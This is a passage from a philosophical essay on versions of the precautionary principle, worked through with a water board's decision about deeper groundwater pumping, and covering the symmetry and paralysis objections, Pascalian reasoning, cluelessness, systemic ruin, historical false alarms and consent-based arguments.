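To find a suitable version, Steel starts with a safety target, counts any failure to meet it as harm, and looks for the least demanding knowledge condition that still gives consistent results. Suppose the board's target is to keep farms in business in the district. If a mere possibility of harm is enough, the board cannot consistently ban deeper pumping, because the ban might bankrupt the farms. Suppose the board instead requires some scientific evidence of harm. The salted aquifers nearby provide such evidence against pumping. If the farms have made a living for years with the water table at 40 metres, and nothing suggests that this will change, there is no such evidence against the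 ban, so the board can consistently refuse the request. Efficiency affects how the farmers keep to the limit. They should use drip irrigation if it would keep them within the limit and costs less than leaving fields empty.

If a drought produced evidence that the farms would fail without the extra water, this version would recommend both imposing and not imposing the ban. The board would have to raise its standard of evidence until only one of the dangers met it. If no such standard existed, the principle could not justify the ban. Steel accepts this consequence, saying, for example, that if no version can consistently recommend a pre-emptive war, the principle cannot justify that war.

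Whether the ban is consistent depends largely on how the board sets its target. If the board aims only to keep the aquifer fresh, bankrupt farms don't count as harm, and the ban is easily consistent. Steel has good reason to reject such a narrow target, because he criticises Sandin for something similar. Sandin argues that giving antibiotics before surgery is a precaution against infection, and that in this context the danger of breeding resistant bacteria doesn't count against it. Steel replies that nothing justifies ignoring a plausible and significant harm of the proposed action.

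Consistency also depends on deciding which harms are bad enough to count. Steel regards climate change as potentially catastrophic because many millions of people could suffer severely, but he doesn't think a carbon tax that reduced world output by 1–3.5% by 2050 would be an economic catastrophe. A reviewer in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews objects that these two easy cases don't provide a general test, or a way to compare a health catastrophe with an economic one. The board would need such a comparison if salted wells and bankrupt farms would harm people in different ways.

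The bioethicist David Resnik's version relies more openly on judgement. It says that people should take reasonable measures to prevent or mitigate threats that are both plausible and serious. The seriousness of a threat depends on how much harm it could do and whether that harm is reversible. A threat is plausible if there are scientific arguments for it, such as an analogy with known cases or a good fit with accepted theory. Resnik distinguishes plausibility from probability, since a threat can be plausible even if it is almost certain not to happen. The salt is a plausible threat because other aquifers have failed, whereas the only argument for the danger from fence posts is that nobody has ruled it out.

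Resnik's criteria for a reasonable measure include effectiveness, proportionality, realism, cost-effectiveness and consistent application. In *The precautionary principle and medical decision making* (2004), he offers much the same rule to doctors and patients who lack evidence about the outcomes of their choices. Resnik's rule lets the board consider what the farmers would lose, which the Charter's ban does not. But two sensible boards could agree that the threat was plausible and serious yet disagree about whether refusing the request was reasonable.

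| Principle | Damage condition | Knowledge condition | Remedy | Request for 5 more metres |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Charter, rule on risky activities | Significant risk to nature | Risk is likely; effects not fully understood | Do not proceed | Forbidden |
| Rio, Principle 15 | Serious or irreversible damage | Less than full certainty | Do not use uncertainty to put off cost-effective measures | Silent |
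| Wingspread, main sentence | Any harm to health or the environment | Some causes not fully established | Some precautionary measure | Permitted with precautions |
| Wingspread, with burden of proof | Any harm to health or the environment | Proponent has not shown safety | Not stated; presumably refusal | Forbidden unless the farmers meet the standard |
| Steel's meta-principle | Serious environmental threat | Uncertainty | Avoid decision rules that uncertainty can paralyse | Silent |
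| Steel's approach, with farming as the target | End of farming | Some scientific evidence | Cheapest consistent precaution | Forbidden if no such evidence counts against refusal |
| Resnik | Serious harm | Plausible threat | Reasonable measures | Depends on the value of the water |

### Are the weak versions trivial?

Critics often present defenders of precautionary principles with a dilemma. A weak version holds only that uncertainty doesn't justify inaction in the face of a serious threat, which the critics call true but trivial because no reasonable person demands complete certainty before taking precautions. Strong versions do constrain people, but critics such as Sunstein charge that they forbid every option, including doing nothing. Sunstein says that "no reasonable person could object" to the weak versions, but he also calls them important, since people buy smoke detectors and fasten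 seat belts against dangers that are far from certain.

Steel answers the charge of triviality by arguing that even a weak principle rules out waiting for proof. This rule is worth stating, even if everyone accepts it in principle, because regulators have repeatedly broken it. For example, they often disregarded the possibility that asbestos caused lung disease because nobody had proved the connection, and by the time someone had, it was too late to prevent severe damage. Steel collects many cases of harm from acting too late, and finds relatively few in which excessive precaution blocked or delayed a useful technology.

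This is a good answer to the charge that weak principles have no content, but such principles still settle few decisions. If the board wants to let the farmers pump, it only needs a reason other than the lack of proof, such as the value of the crops. To reach a decision about the 5 metres, the board has to say how much evidence is enough and what action should follow from it.

Turner and Hartzell doubt that anyone can make the principle precise in this way without making it less plausible. If the board needs very little evidence before it acts, it will often act without knowing how the salt gets in, or whether pumping fresh water back into the ground would keep the salt out or waste the district's money. If it insists on understanding the route first, it again has to wait until the science is settled.

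## The symmetry objection

A water board that demands less evidence before acting against a danger has to act against more dangers, including some that its own precautions will create. Critics therefore object that precautionary reasoning may forbid countless other activities, the precaution itself, or doing nothing, as well as the activity it was meant to stop. They often treat these three objections as one, but a reply that answers one can leave another unanswered.

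### Three charges

Suppose the water table is 40 metres down and the board has three options. It can let the farmers pump down to 45 metres, order them to cut back until the water table recovers to 30, or leave pumping as it is. Cutting back is the precautionary option. The board's rule is to reject any option that might lead to a catastrophe.

The rule forbids pumping to 45 metres. It also forbids fence posts, a new road, a row of deep-rooted trees and the test drilling that might show where the threshold lies, because each might crack the clay. The district could obey the rule consistently by giving up all these things, but that would be an absurd sacrifice. Anyone who applies the rule to pumping but not to fences has to explain the difference.

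Cutting back might ruin the harvest, bankrupt the farms and drive people out of the district. The rule therefore forbids the precaution that people use it to defend. The board could still obey the rule if some other option were safe.

Even if the board leaves the pumps alone, salt could already be creeping inland from a threshold that was crossed unnoticed, or a drought could kill the crops at the present rate of pumping. The rule therefore forbids doing nothing as well, and only then is the board paralysed, because it has no permitted option left.

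If the precaution is only to refrain from something new, taking it is the same as doing nothing. The two differ when the precaution requires the board to act, for instance by restricting existing pumping.

### Manson's catastrophe principle

Neil Manson stated the reasoning in its most extreme form to criticise it. As Turner and Hartzell explain, his "catastrophe principle" calls for a remedy whenever an activity might have a catastrophic effect. "Might" means only that the effect is possible for all anyone knows. The table shows the board's choice in the principle's terms.

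| | Present pumping will let in the salt | Present pumping will not let in the salt |
|---|---|---|
| Cut back | Smaller harvests | Smaller harvests |
| Carry on | Catastrophe | Full harvests |

Cutting back causes a modest loss in both columns, while carrying on causes a catastrophe in the first. The principle therefore requires the board to cut back, however improbable the first column is.

The argument resembles Pascal's wager. In the seventeenth century, Blaise Pascal argued that people who doubt God's existence should try to believe, because belief requires little sacrifice and could bring an infinite reward. Hájek and Jackson set out the calculation in *Pascalian Expectations and Explorations*. If God exists with probability p, the expected value of believing is p × ∞ plus a finite amount, which is infinite for any p above zero. The expected value of not believing is finite, so believing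 has the higher expected value however small p is. Turner and Hartzell suggest reading the wager as a precaution against eternal suffering, which brings it even closer to the catastrophe principle. Hájek and Jackson doubt that Pascal thought damnation was infinitely bad, but the argument works the same way with an infinite loss.

The best-known reply to Pascal's wager is the many-gods objection. For all anyone knows, there is a God who rewards people for following the evidence and severely punishes those who believe in order to protect themselves. If this God also has a probability above zero, believing could bring an infinite loss as well as an infinite gain, and the calculation no longer favours belief.

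Manson raised the same objection to the catastrophe principle, since any remedy might itself lead to a catastrophe. *Pascalian Wagering and Catastrophic Risk* (Rendall 2017) repeats Manson's example, in which cuts to greenhouse gas emissions cause a worldwide depression, militarist governments come to power, and a nuclear war follows. In the district example, the objection adds a column to the table.

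| | Present pumping will let in the salt | Cutting back will ruin the farms | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cut back | Smaller harvests | Catastrophe | Smaller harvests |
| Carry on | Catastrophe | Full harvests | Full harvests |

Both rows now contain a catastrophe. If the board asks only whether an option could end in catastrophe, it has no reason to prefer either.

Infinite stakes cause problems even without a rival god. Hájek and Jackson imagine someone who will believe in God only if a coin lands heads. Half of infinity is still infinity, so by Pascal's arithmetic tossing the coin is as good as believing outright, and so is believing only if a one-in-a-million lottery ticket wins. Similarly, if losing the aquifer were infinitely bad, cutting back would be no better than continuing as before, because a later board might reverse the decision and let the salt in.

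### An exception for catastrophic remedies

Manson held that a possible catastrophe cannot compel anyone to adopt a remedy unless they know that the remedy will not cause one. One repair is to require the remedy unless it may itself be catastrophic. *Final paper for PHIL321*, a student essay from jzhao.xyz that quotes Manson on this point, considers such an exception and concludes that the principle is still incoherent.

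It is more accurate to call the amended principle consistent but useless. Nobody can rule out every way a remedy might end in catastrophe, so as long as "may" keeps its old meaning, the exception always applies and the principle never requires anything. Cutting back may ruin the farms, and a barrier against the sea may crack the clay, so the board does not have to do either.

The board could set a higher standard for the exception and cut back unless there is evidence that cutting back would be catastrophic. The board would then have an answer, but it would depend on which option someone called the remedy. If no aquifer on this coast had ever turned salty, and there were no evidence of danger from pumping or cutting back, an environmentalist could say that the aquifer may fail, so the board must cut back. A farmer could say that the crops may fail, so the board must allow deeper pumping.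 Both would be applying the principle correctly. To avoid this, the board has to demand evidence on both sides, and then a bare possibility of catastrophe no longer justifies a remedy.

### Sunstein's charge of paralysis

Sunstein criticises a strong precautionary principle that requires governments to regulate any possible danger to people or the environment, however speculative the evidence and however high the cost. He grants that the risk must have a minimal scientific plausibility, but argues that the principle still forbids both regulating and not regulating, because regulation also creates plausible risks. In *Au-delà du principe de précaution*, Sunstein (2010) writes that the principle "bans what it simultaneously mandates".

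Regulation can do harm by taking away something useful. Long trials protect patients from unsafe drugs, but they also delay drugs that would have saved lives. Genetically modified crops may damage ecosystems, yet banning them may deprive poor countries of cheaper and healthier food. Regulation can also push people towards a dangerous substitute. A country that gives up nuclear power will probably burn more coal, and the materials that replace asbestos carry risks of their own. Sunstein thinks wealthy countries are probably justified in banning the insecticide DDT, but in some poor countries it is the cheapest and most effective protection against malaria.

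Even the cost of a regulation may cause deaths, because poorer people tend to be less healthy. Sunstein applies this to a proposal to lower the US limit for arsenic in drinking water from 50 to 10 parts per billion. In the worst case, the old limit was causing more than 100 deaths a year, but the new one might save as few as six lives. The new limit would cost over $200 million a year. Sunstein cites estimates ranging from one death per $7 million of regulatory spending to one per $50 million, so the new limit might cause between 4 and 29 deaths a year. The Environmental Protection Agency also worried that higher water bills would drive people to heavily contaminated private wells. The strong principle therefore counts against both limits.

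Sunstein stresses that the link between spending and deaths is disputed. But if we take the figures at face value and leave out the private wells, they can still support a decision. If every 50 million dollars spent causes one death, the new limit prevents more deaths than it causes, even on the lowest estimate of its benefits. If every 7 million does, the answer depends on how many people the arsenic is killing. The strong principle gives no answer in either case, because its only test is whether each limit poses a plausible risk.

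Sunstein argues that many people find the principle helpful, even if it forbids everything, because they notice only some of the risks. They mind losses more than missed gains, assume that nature is benign, and dwell on dangers that come easily to mind. During the sniper attacks around Washington in October 2002, some people took precautions that involved extra driving and so probably put themselves in more danger. Sunstein (2003), in *Beyond the Precautionary Principle*, recommends "wide viewscreens" for regulators, who should look at all the important effects of a decision.

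A risk trade-off occurs when reducing one risk increases another. Such trade-offs are common, but the added risk may be much smaller than the risk removed. Side effects can also be good. For example, farmers who switch to drip irrigation to save water can also spend less on electricity. Steel complains that people who analyse risk trade-offs ignore the good side effects of regulation and so end up arguing against it. In his review of Steel, Manson replies that this is a criticism of those people rather than of their method, which allows them to count both good and bad side effects.

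### Demanding evidence

*Five charges against the precautionary principle* (Sandin, Peterson and colleagues, 2002) defends the principle against the charge that it is absolutist, meaning that it forces people to worry about extremely unlikely events. The paper illustrates the charge with an invented food additive, R&D Orange No. 17, which has one chance in 10 billion billion of giving someone cancer over a 70-year life. An absolutist would have to ban it. An absolutist would also have to forbid both taking tomorrow off work and going to work, since either might start a chaotic chain of events that leads to a world war. Sweden's national fishermen's association raised a similar objection when it told the government that applying the principle to fisheries would mean an end to all fishing.

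Sandin and colleagues reply that acting without full proof is different from acting without any evidence. They could find no authoritative version of the principle that requires precautions without specific evidence of danger. Some versions explicitly demand evidence. A 1985 Swedish law on chemicals, for example, required a "reasonable scientific foundation". Regulators can also adopt a de minimis cut-off, a probability below which they ignore a threat. They only need to know whether the threat's probability is below the cut-off, not its exact value, and more cautious regulators can set a lower cut-off.

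This is a good answer to the charge that the principle forbids countless other activities. Nothing suggests that fence posts crack clay, so the board can approve the fence and still refuse deeper pumping. The answer also works against objections based on purely imaginary dangers of the precaution.

The cut-off doesn't help when there is evidence on both sides. Steel points out that if the harms of a precaution also pass the cut-off, the principle recommends both for and against the precaution. Some defenders of Pascal's wager face a similar problem. They would consider only established religions, which excludes gods invented for the sake of argument but still leaves several religions to choose from. In the district, the salted aquifers nearby are evidence against deeper pumping, and in a severe drought the dying crops would be evidence against reducing pumping.

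Sandin and colleagues reply separately to the objection about risk trade-offs, arguing that the fault lies in framing the decision too narrowly. Regulators in a poor country who treat pesticides purely as an environmental threat may ban them and cause a famine, but they could make the same mistake by maximising expected value if they left food out of the calculation. The remedy is to include the effect on the harvest in the decision, and to apply the precautionary principle to the precautions it recommends.

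Widening the decision is sensible and close to what Sunstein wants, but it exposes the conflict without resolving it. Once the regulators consider both the environment and the harvest, a principle that counts against any option posing a serious threat counts against both the pesticides and the ban. Steel notes that critics are complaining about this kind of contradiction, which arises within a single framing of the decision.

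### Serious threats and unequal sides

The economist Alan Randall answers Sunstein more directly. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Randall thinks Sunstein tacitly assumes that any risk at all triggers the principle, and that the risks of acting and not acting are usually equal. Both assumptions are doubtful, because most versions of the principle apply only to severe dangers, and the risks in past disputes over regulation were rarely so balanced. Steel agrees, because governments acted too late in many cases and were too cautious in relatively few. On this view, the argument for paralysis depends on treating every danger as equally serious. Randall (2011), in *Commonsense precaution or paralysis of fear?*, sums up the defenders' idea as "extraordinary risks call for extraordinary precaution".

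Restricting the principle to severe dangers removes much of the conflict in Sunstein's examples. A few deaths from the cost of a water regulation are serious but not catastrophic, so a principle about catastrophes would not count them against the regulation. Randall is less fair in suggesting that nobody holds the view Sunstein attacks, because the main sentence of the Wingspread Statement applies to any threat of harm to health or the environment, however small.

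The other assumption matters less than Randall supposes, because paralysis doesn't require the two sides to be equal. Suppose the board must reject any option with at least a 1% chance of catastrophe. If deeper pumping has an 8% chance of ruining the district and cutting back has a 2% chance, the board must reject both, even though deeper pumping is four times as dangerous. The difference helps only if the board may compare the options instead of rejecting every one that fails the test. Randall does want it to compare them, since he says a precaution should not raise the overall level of threat. Sunstein likewise says that a principle that weighed the various risks would be sensible, so the two agree on more than their dispute suggests.

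Steel's demand for consistency is meant to prevent the contradiction, but it can be very hard to meet when a precaution is expensive. *Constraints on the Precautionary Principle and the Problem of Uncertainty* (2017) examines a proposal by Kramer and colleagues to count opportunity costs, the benefits that the same resources could have brought elsewhere, as harms, and warns that the implications could be devastating. For instance, the money for a sea barrier could have paid for a hospital. If missing out on the hospital is enough to trigger the principle, hardly any expensive precaution will pass Steel's test. But a board that ignored such losses altogether could approve a precaution that led to more deaths than it prevented.

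### Whether rival possibilities cancel out

Some defenders of precaution welcome the comparison with Pascal. Haller, in *A Prudential Argument for Precaution under Uncertainty and High Risk*, offers a Pascalian argument that precaution is prudent even for people unconvinced by the models that predict disaster. Such defenders need an answer to the many-gods objection, and Rendall replies that the objection depends on infinite stakes. The ruin of the planet would be an enormous but finite loss, so its probability still matters. Raising emissions and cutting them could each impoverish the world permanently, but raising them is much more likely to do so. Scientists understand how greenhouse gases warm the planet, while several improbable events would have to occur for emission cuts to lead to nuclear war.

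Rendall adds that a cautious policy can be right even if the theory behind it is probably wrong. Suppose you think there is a 60% chance that your house has a 1 in 10,000 risk of burning down this year, and a 40% chance that the risk is 1 in 1,000. Insurance that would pay you $500,000 has an expected payout of about $230, so it is worth buying at $200 even though the lower estimate of the risk is more likely to be correct. Two opposed forecasts can therefore be equally credible without cancelling out, because being wrong about one may do far more harm than being wrong about the other.

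Probability may matter even when the stakes are infinite. Hájek and Jackson cite an argument by Jackson and Rogers that anyone should prefer a 90% chance of an infinite reward to a 10% chance of it. The usual expected-value arithmetic gives both chances the same infinite value, which may be a reason to change the arithmetic. A defender of Pascal could then admit that many gods are possible and still bet on the most probable one.

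The reply works less well for threats that people have made up. Hájek and Jackson discuss Pascal's mugging, in which a mugger offers Pascal 1,000 quadrillion extra days of happy life for his wallet. Pascal gives the promise a probability of only 1 in 10 quadrillion, but its expected value is still 100 happy days, and the wallet is worth only one. Hiller and Hasan suggest that he should also imagine a second mugger who offers the same reward for keeping the wallet. If the two promises are equally probable, they cancel out.

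Rendall doubts that such possibilities cancel exactly. Television broadcasts might attract aliens who would destroy the Earth, or aliens who would save it from some other threat. It would be a remarkable coincidence if both were exactly equally likely, and Rendall thinks that without better information it is rational to rely on even a flimsy analogy or a vague hunch. He accepts that the question about broadcasts is worth taking seriously, just as it was reasonable to consider whether the first atomic bomb might ignite the atmosphere, even if the chance was only about three in a million.

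A fire in the atmosphere was a better case for concern than the aliens, because physicists could investigate how it might start. If a hunch were enough, a farmer who felt that the fence posts were slightly more likely to crack the clay than to strengthen it would have to consider the possible loss of the whole aquifer, and a large enough loss would outweigh any benefit from the fence. Comparing the two sides therefore solves the problem for the precaution but may revive it for countless other activities. Rendall would reserve special precaution for a few truly apocalyptic threats, and he emphasises that the mechanism behind climate change is well understood. In practice, his position comes close to Sandin and colleagues' demand for evidence.

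### Which charges survive

The table sets each reply against the charge that precautionary reasoning forbids other activities, the precaution or doing nothing.

| Reply | Other activities | The precaution | Doing nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demand evidence or use a cut-off (Sandin and colleagues) | Answered where there is no real evidence of danger | Survives if evidence also counts against the precaution | Survives if evidence counts against the present course |
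| Consider only severe dangers (Randall) | Answered for minor harms | Survives if the precaution could be catastrophic | Survives if the present course could be catastrophic |
| Use a version that does not condemn its own precaution (Steel) | Answered if that version also demands evidence | Answered if such a version exists | No longer paralysing if such a version exists |
| Compare probabilities and losses (Rendall) | Answered only if mere hunches do not count | Answered if the precaution is clearly less dangerous | No longer paralysing if one option is clearly best |

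All three charges succeed against Manson's catastrophe principle, because each of these replies would require its defenders either to give up bare possibility as the standard or to take probability into account. Principles that require evidence of a severe danger fare much better. They don't forbid fences, and they conflict with themselves only when there is evidence that every available option could be catastrophic.

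During a severe drought in the district, a higher standard of evidence could easily exclude both dangers or neither. The board then has to decide which possible catastrophe should weigh more, on grounds that the precautionary principle does not supply.

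## Grounds for treating one possible catastrophe as weightier than another

In the drought, the board can let the farmers lower the water table from 40 metres to 45, which may let in the salt, or hold it at 40, which may ruin the farms. Defenders of precaution have proposed several reasons for giving one such danger more weight than another: better evidence, a worse kind of harm, the history of ignored warnings, and moral rules about harm and consent. Such a reason can settle the choice only if it does not support the other option equally well.

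### Evidence on one side

A danger with a known mechanism, a precedent or a credible model deserves more weight than one that somebody has only imagined. In an ordinary year, this is enough reason to refuse the farmers' request, because nearby aquifers have failed and nothing suggests that the farms would fail without deeper pumping.

In *Cluelessness*, the philosopher Hilary Greaves explains why merely imagined effects can be left out when comparing possible catastrophes. Helping an old lady across the road delays a few strangers by a few seconds, which may change which children they conceive and so lead to an extra dictator in the next century. Greaves denies that these remote effects actually fade or cancel out. If each were equally likely to be good or bad, like a coin toss, the net effect of a hundred times as many would typically be about ten times as large.

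The expected values do cancel, because for every story in which helping the old lady leads to a dictator, there is an equally plausible one in which not helping her does. Someone who gives both stories the same probability can ignore them when comparing the two acts. Greaves calls this simple cluelessness. Similarly, a new fence might set off a chain of accidents that ends with a crack in the clay, but so might the lack of a fence.

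James Lenman objects that this reasoning relies on the principle of indifference, which gives possibilities equal probabilities when no evidence favours any of them. The principle can give the same event different probabilities, depending on how the possibilities are listed. If you know only that someone will take a book from a shelf, the probability that it is red is 1/2 if you list "red" and "not red", but 1/10 if you list ten colours. The uniform prior for the aquifer has the same weakness. If the aquifer narrows towards the bottom, a prior that is uniform over depth is not uniform over the volume of water pumped. Greaves replies that the contradictions refute only an unrestricted version of the principle. Medical statisticians rely on some form of it whenever they start from a prior that favours no result. The case for equal probabilities is especially clear when two stories differ only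 in which act comes first in the chain.

Complex cluelessness is harder to escape. It arises when there are reasons to expect one act to have better long-run effects, different reasons to expect the same of the other act, and no clear way to weigh them. Greaves's example is a charity that protects children from malaria with bednets. The children who survive will add to the population, and there are serious arguments both that the world has too many people and that it has too few. These arguments are not symmetrical, so they may not balance. *The Cluelessness Objection Revisited* (2019) rejects the distinction between simple and complex cases and concludes that cluelessness is a worse problem than Greaves believes.

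The drought resembles the complex case. The evidence about salt comes from rocks and failed wells, and the evidence about the farms comes from dying crops and unpaid debts, so the board cannot assume that the two cancel. Greaves explores representing a position like the board's with several sets of probabilities held at once. Suppose the board holds all four of the earlier priors. If five more metres would bring in 3 million euros, it should go on under some of them and stop under others. A liberal rule forbids an option only if some alternative is better under every prior, so the board may either go on or stop. A restrictive rule forbids an option if some alternative is better under even one prior, so the board may do neither and is paralysed again.

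Evidence is also easier to collect for some dangers than for others. Dying crops are plain to see, while a threshold can't be seen until it has been crossed. The philosopher Rupert Read, in *How to think responsibly about the climate crisis, via precautionary reasoning*, argues that poor models strengthen the case for precaution, because the truth may be worse than the forecast as well as better. When an activity has a small upside and an open-ended downside, he thinks people can decide against it without detailed modelling. This is a good reason not to dismiss the salt merely because nobody can predict when it will arrive. But in the drought the farmers can make the same argument about harvest forecasts, and both sides have a lot to lose.

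### Ruin that spreads

In *The Precautionary Principle (with Application to the Genetic Modification of Organisms)*, Taleb, Read and colleagues (2014) argue that precaution should apply only when an action could cause ruin that spreads through a whole system, such as humanity or the global environment. They define ruin as a loss from which a system cannot recover, and they would prohibit such an action until scientists are nearly certain that it is safe. For local harms, they accept ordinary comparisons of costs and benefits.

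This restriction removes many of the absurd examples. A pedestrian who crosses the road may die, but the harm does not spread to other people. Taleb and colleagues likewise leave small amounts of nuclear power to ordinary risk management, because the damage from an accident would be local. They place genetically modified crops under the precautionary principle for two reasons. Modified plants can crossbreed with wild ones, after which nobody could separate them, and farmers grow the same few varieties over huge areas.

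Their main argument is that small chances of ruin add up. If each exposure has an independent probability p of causing ruin, the probability of ruin within n exposures is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

If each exposure carries a 1 in 10,000 risk of ruin, the cumulative chance of ruin is about 1% after 100 exposures, 63% after 10,000 and 99% after 50,000. Someone who accepts the risk once because it is small has the same reason to accept it again, and a policy of accepting it every time almost certainly ends in ruin. Taleb and colleagues conclude that people should treat any genuine risk of total ruin as if the ruin were inevitable.

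The calculation is correct, but it requires the exposures to continue and the hazard not to shrink too quickly. If each hazard were half the one before, starting at 1 in 10,000, the total would never reach 1 in 5,000. With a fixed threshold, returning to a safe depth adds no danger, and taking more, smaller steps does not raise the total hazard. The formula fits a danger that arises anew each time, such as a winter storm that might flood the wells with sea water.

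The dangers of taking a precaution can also add up. If holding the water table at 40 metres gave the farms a 2% chance of ruin in each drought, they would have about a 50% chance of ruin over 35 droughts.

Taleb and colleagues also argue that permanent ruin is infinitely bad, because they measure harm by adding up the destruction over all the time it lasts. No finite benefit could then outweigh even a tiny chance of ruin. But the many-gods objection applies again, since giving up an activity may also carry some tiny chance of permanent ruin.

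Supporters of genetically modified crops make a more practical version of this objection when they warn that banning the crops could cause famine. *Justifying the Precautionary Principle as a political principle* (Bermejo-Luque and Rodríguez-Alcázar, 2023) adds that people easily overlook such losses because they do not miss what they never had, and that limits on modified crops or nuclear power might leave later generations short of food or energy.

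Taleb and colleagues call it deceitful to defend genetically modified crops by appealing to famine, and compare it to urging people to play Russian roulette to escape poverty. Their better reply is that hunger has safer remedies. They blame it on bad economic and agricultural policies, and estimate that the maize the United States turns into ethanol could feed two-thirds of a billion people. If they are right, the crops are unnecessary and the famine argument fails. But this reply depends on comparing the alternatives, so it would not help where no safer remedy existed. Someone who will starve without the prize faces a harder choice than a poor man who can refuse to play and stay alive.

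When a system already faces ruin, Taleb and colleagues prefer removing the cause to adding a new intervention, which might have dangerous side effects. The board should therefore reduce pumping before it tries building a barrier against the sea. This is sensible if the district can manage with less water, but in a drought, taking away water that everyone's livelihood depends on is as drastic as building something new.

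The principle applies to neither danger in the aquifer story, because the loss of one district's wells or farms is local. It could justify giving one danger more weight if only that one could spread, as salt might if connected aquifers ran along the whole coast. Even if both harms are local, salt may deserve more weight because it is permanent. New farmers could move onto land that still had fresh water, and keeping that possibility open is itself a reason to wait.

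### Late warnings and false alarms

Some defenders of precaution argue from history. The European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings* (2001) describes 14 hazards that governments and others once regarded as harmless. In 1898 a British factory inspector, Lucy Deane, reported that asbestos dust was injuring workers. The government decided to ban white asbestos in 1998, when asbestos was killing about 3,000 people a year in the United Kingdom.

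According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Steel uses such cases to argue that people who keep making the same type of serious error should look for a corrective. He thinks a precautionary principle would correct the habit of acting too late. In his account, delay is more likely when an influential group will gain soon and the harm is uncertain or will fall on people far away or in the future.

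The 14 cases can show why people should heed warnings, but not how often warnings are right. The European Environment Agency chose the cases from well-known hazards, so every warning in the volume had already proved true. Many of the contributors had taken part in the events they described. For example, Joe Farman, who wrote about the chemicals that damage the ozone layer, had discovered the ozone hole. The agency disclosed these connections. It also asked industry representatives for examples of unnecessary precaution, but found none of their suggestions suitable.

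The European Environment Agency acknowledged this gap and tried to fill it in a second volume, published in 2013. For that volume, Hansen and Tickner, in *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, examined 88 cases that critics had described as false alarms. They counted a case as a false alarm only if regulators had acted against the suspected danger and later evidence gave at least "high confidence", meaning 67–95%, that the danger was not real. Only four cases passed:

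- a US programme to vaccinate the whole population against swine flu in 1976
- US warning labels on the sweetener saccharin
- US restrictions on treating food with radiation
- a US decision to plant extra maize in case a crop disease returned

About a third of the 88 dangers turned out to be real, and the evidence on another third was still unsettled. In the remaining cases, regulators had never acted, critics had considered only one of several hazards, or the precaution had threatened to create a new danger.

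Hansen and Tickner conclude that the fear of false alarms is misplaced. Their review undermines the critics' lists, which included many real dangers. But it does not show that only 4 in 88 precautions are mistaken, because the cases came from complaints in the literature, mostly from a few books, and nobody knows how well they represent precautions in general. If regulators had acted in the unsettled third of cases and every suspected danger there proved harmless, false alarms would be about as common in the sample as real risks. It is very hard to establish that something is harmless. The International Agency for Research on Cancer had classed only one substance as probably not causing cancer in people.

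The review also does not count a precaution as a false alarm if the original danger was real but the precaution created another, and this omission matters for the symmetry objection. In the late 1970s, US officials considered banning nitrites, which preserve meat but can form chemicals that cause cancer. A ban might have led to more deaths from botulism, a rare but often fatal form of food poisoning. Officials instead reduced the amount of nitrite in bacon and required an additive that blocks the harmful reaction. Hansen and Tickner reasonably regard this as good risk management. But a count of precautions against unreal dangers cannot show how often precautions do more harm than good.

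A fairer sample would include warnings whether or not they later proved true. Resources' *True Warnings and False Alarms* describes a book by Allan Mazur whose sample comes closer to this. Mazur took 31 public controversies of 1948–1971 from an earlier researcher's list and judged them a generation later, when more was known. His sample still leaves out warnings that never became controversial.

Each side can cite a case in its favour, such as asbestos for the farmers' opponents and swine flu for the farmers. In 1976, 12 soldiers at a base in New Jersey caught a new strain of flu that resembled the one behind the 1918–1919 pandemic, and one of them died. The government vaccinated 40 million people, but the epidemic never came, and the programme caused some deaths. Hansen and Tickner still think the decision may have been reasonable on the evidence at the time. One adviser had suggested making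 the vaccine but storing it until there were clearer signs of an epidemic.

Historical cases are a clearer guide when a mistaken precaution would do little harm. In 1854 the physician John Snow recommended removing the handle of a water pump in London because he suspected that its water was spreading cholera. Most experts rejected his theory. But people nearby could use cleaner piped water, so a mistake would have caused only inconvenience, as the European Environment Agency points out. The farmers have no second supply, so they could lose their farms if a precaution taken during the drought proved mistaken.

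Steel's explanation is more useful to the board than any tally of past errors. The farmers will gain from deeper pumping this season, while much of the harm from salt would fall on later residents, so the board should guard against neglecting the salt. This is a reason to investigate the salt properly and distrust excuses for delay, but not to think salt damage more probable than the ruin of the farms.

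### Causing harm and imposing risk

The remaining proposals are moral. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports an argument by the philosopher Stephen John that a government's duty not to harm its people outweighs its duty to benefit them. On this argument, a regulatory decision that causes harm is worse than one that deprives people of a benefit. In an ordinary year, this favours refusing the farmers' request, since salted wells are a harm and extra crops are a benefit.

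In the drought, whether the board causes harm or only allows it depends on how people describe the choice. The farmers can say that the board's refusal would ruin them, and the board can reply that the drought would ruin them and that it only withheld extra water. That reply would be much weaker if the board ordered them to pump less than before, because it would be taking away water they already had. The farmers can also point out that if salt entered after the board granted the request, they would have caused the harm and the board would only have allowed it. A board that cared only about harm it caused directly might never restrict pumping.

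The harm principle, under which a government may restrict people's freedom to prevent harm to others, deals with this last difficulty. It gives the board grounds to restrict what the farmers do when it harms their neighbours. Some philosophers extend the principle to harms that are uncertain but severe and scientifically plausible. But it does not determine how much harm the board may do to the farmers to protect everyone else.

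Another moral argument concerns consent. Petrenko and McArthur, whose view Bermejo-Luque and Rodríguez-Alcázar discuss, accept that people may sometimes play Russian roulette with their own lives. But they hold that it is wrong to play it with someone else's life without consent, even if the chance of killing that person is one in many millions and no matter how much anyone would gain. On this view, the farmers may not gamble with an aquifer that also supplies a nearby town unless the townspeople agree.

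Taken literally, the rule would also forbid driving past a pedestrian, because the driver imposes a tiny risk of death on someone who has not agreed to it. Bermejo-Luque and Rodríguez-Alcázar offer a more workable account, in which precaution is a political principle for societies that want to avoid imposing such risks but also have other aims. The board can then weigh the lack of consent against the value of the harvest.

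Precautions can also impose risks on people who have not consented to them. The farm workers who would lose their jobs have not agreed to the board's decision, just as people in poor countries may not have agreed to a pesticide ban that exposes them to malaria. Future residents cannot consent to either option.

Simon Caney avoids some of these problems in his argument about climate change by considering who gains from a risk and who bears it. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he argues that nearly all the benefits of continued high emissions go to affluent people, while poor people bear much of the danger. He also argues that affluent people could pay for strict cuts without anyone losing their human rights. If both claims are true, there is a strong reason to favour cuts, because the people taking the risk are not the ones in most danger and the precaution does not threaten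 anyone's rights.

In the district, Caney's argument has little force if only the farmers use the aquifer, because they would mostly be risking their own water. It is stronger if the town depends on the aquifer too, but in a drought the precaution might leave poor farm workers with nothing. The town could prevent that by paying the farmers and their workers to leave the water in the ground until the rains return. The precaution would then cost the town money, but it would not be a catastrophe for the farmers and workers.

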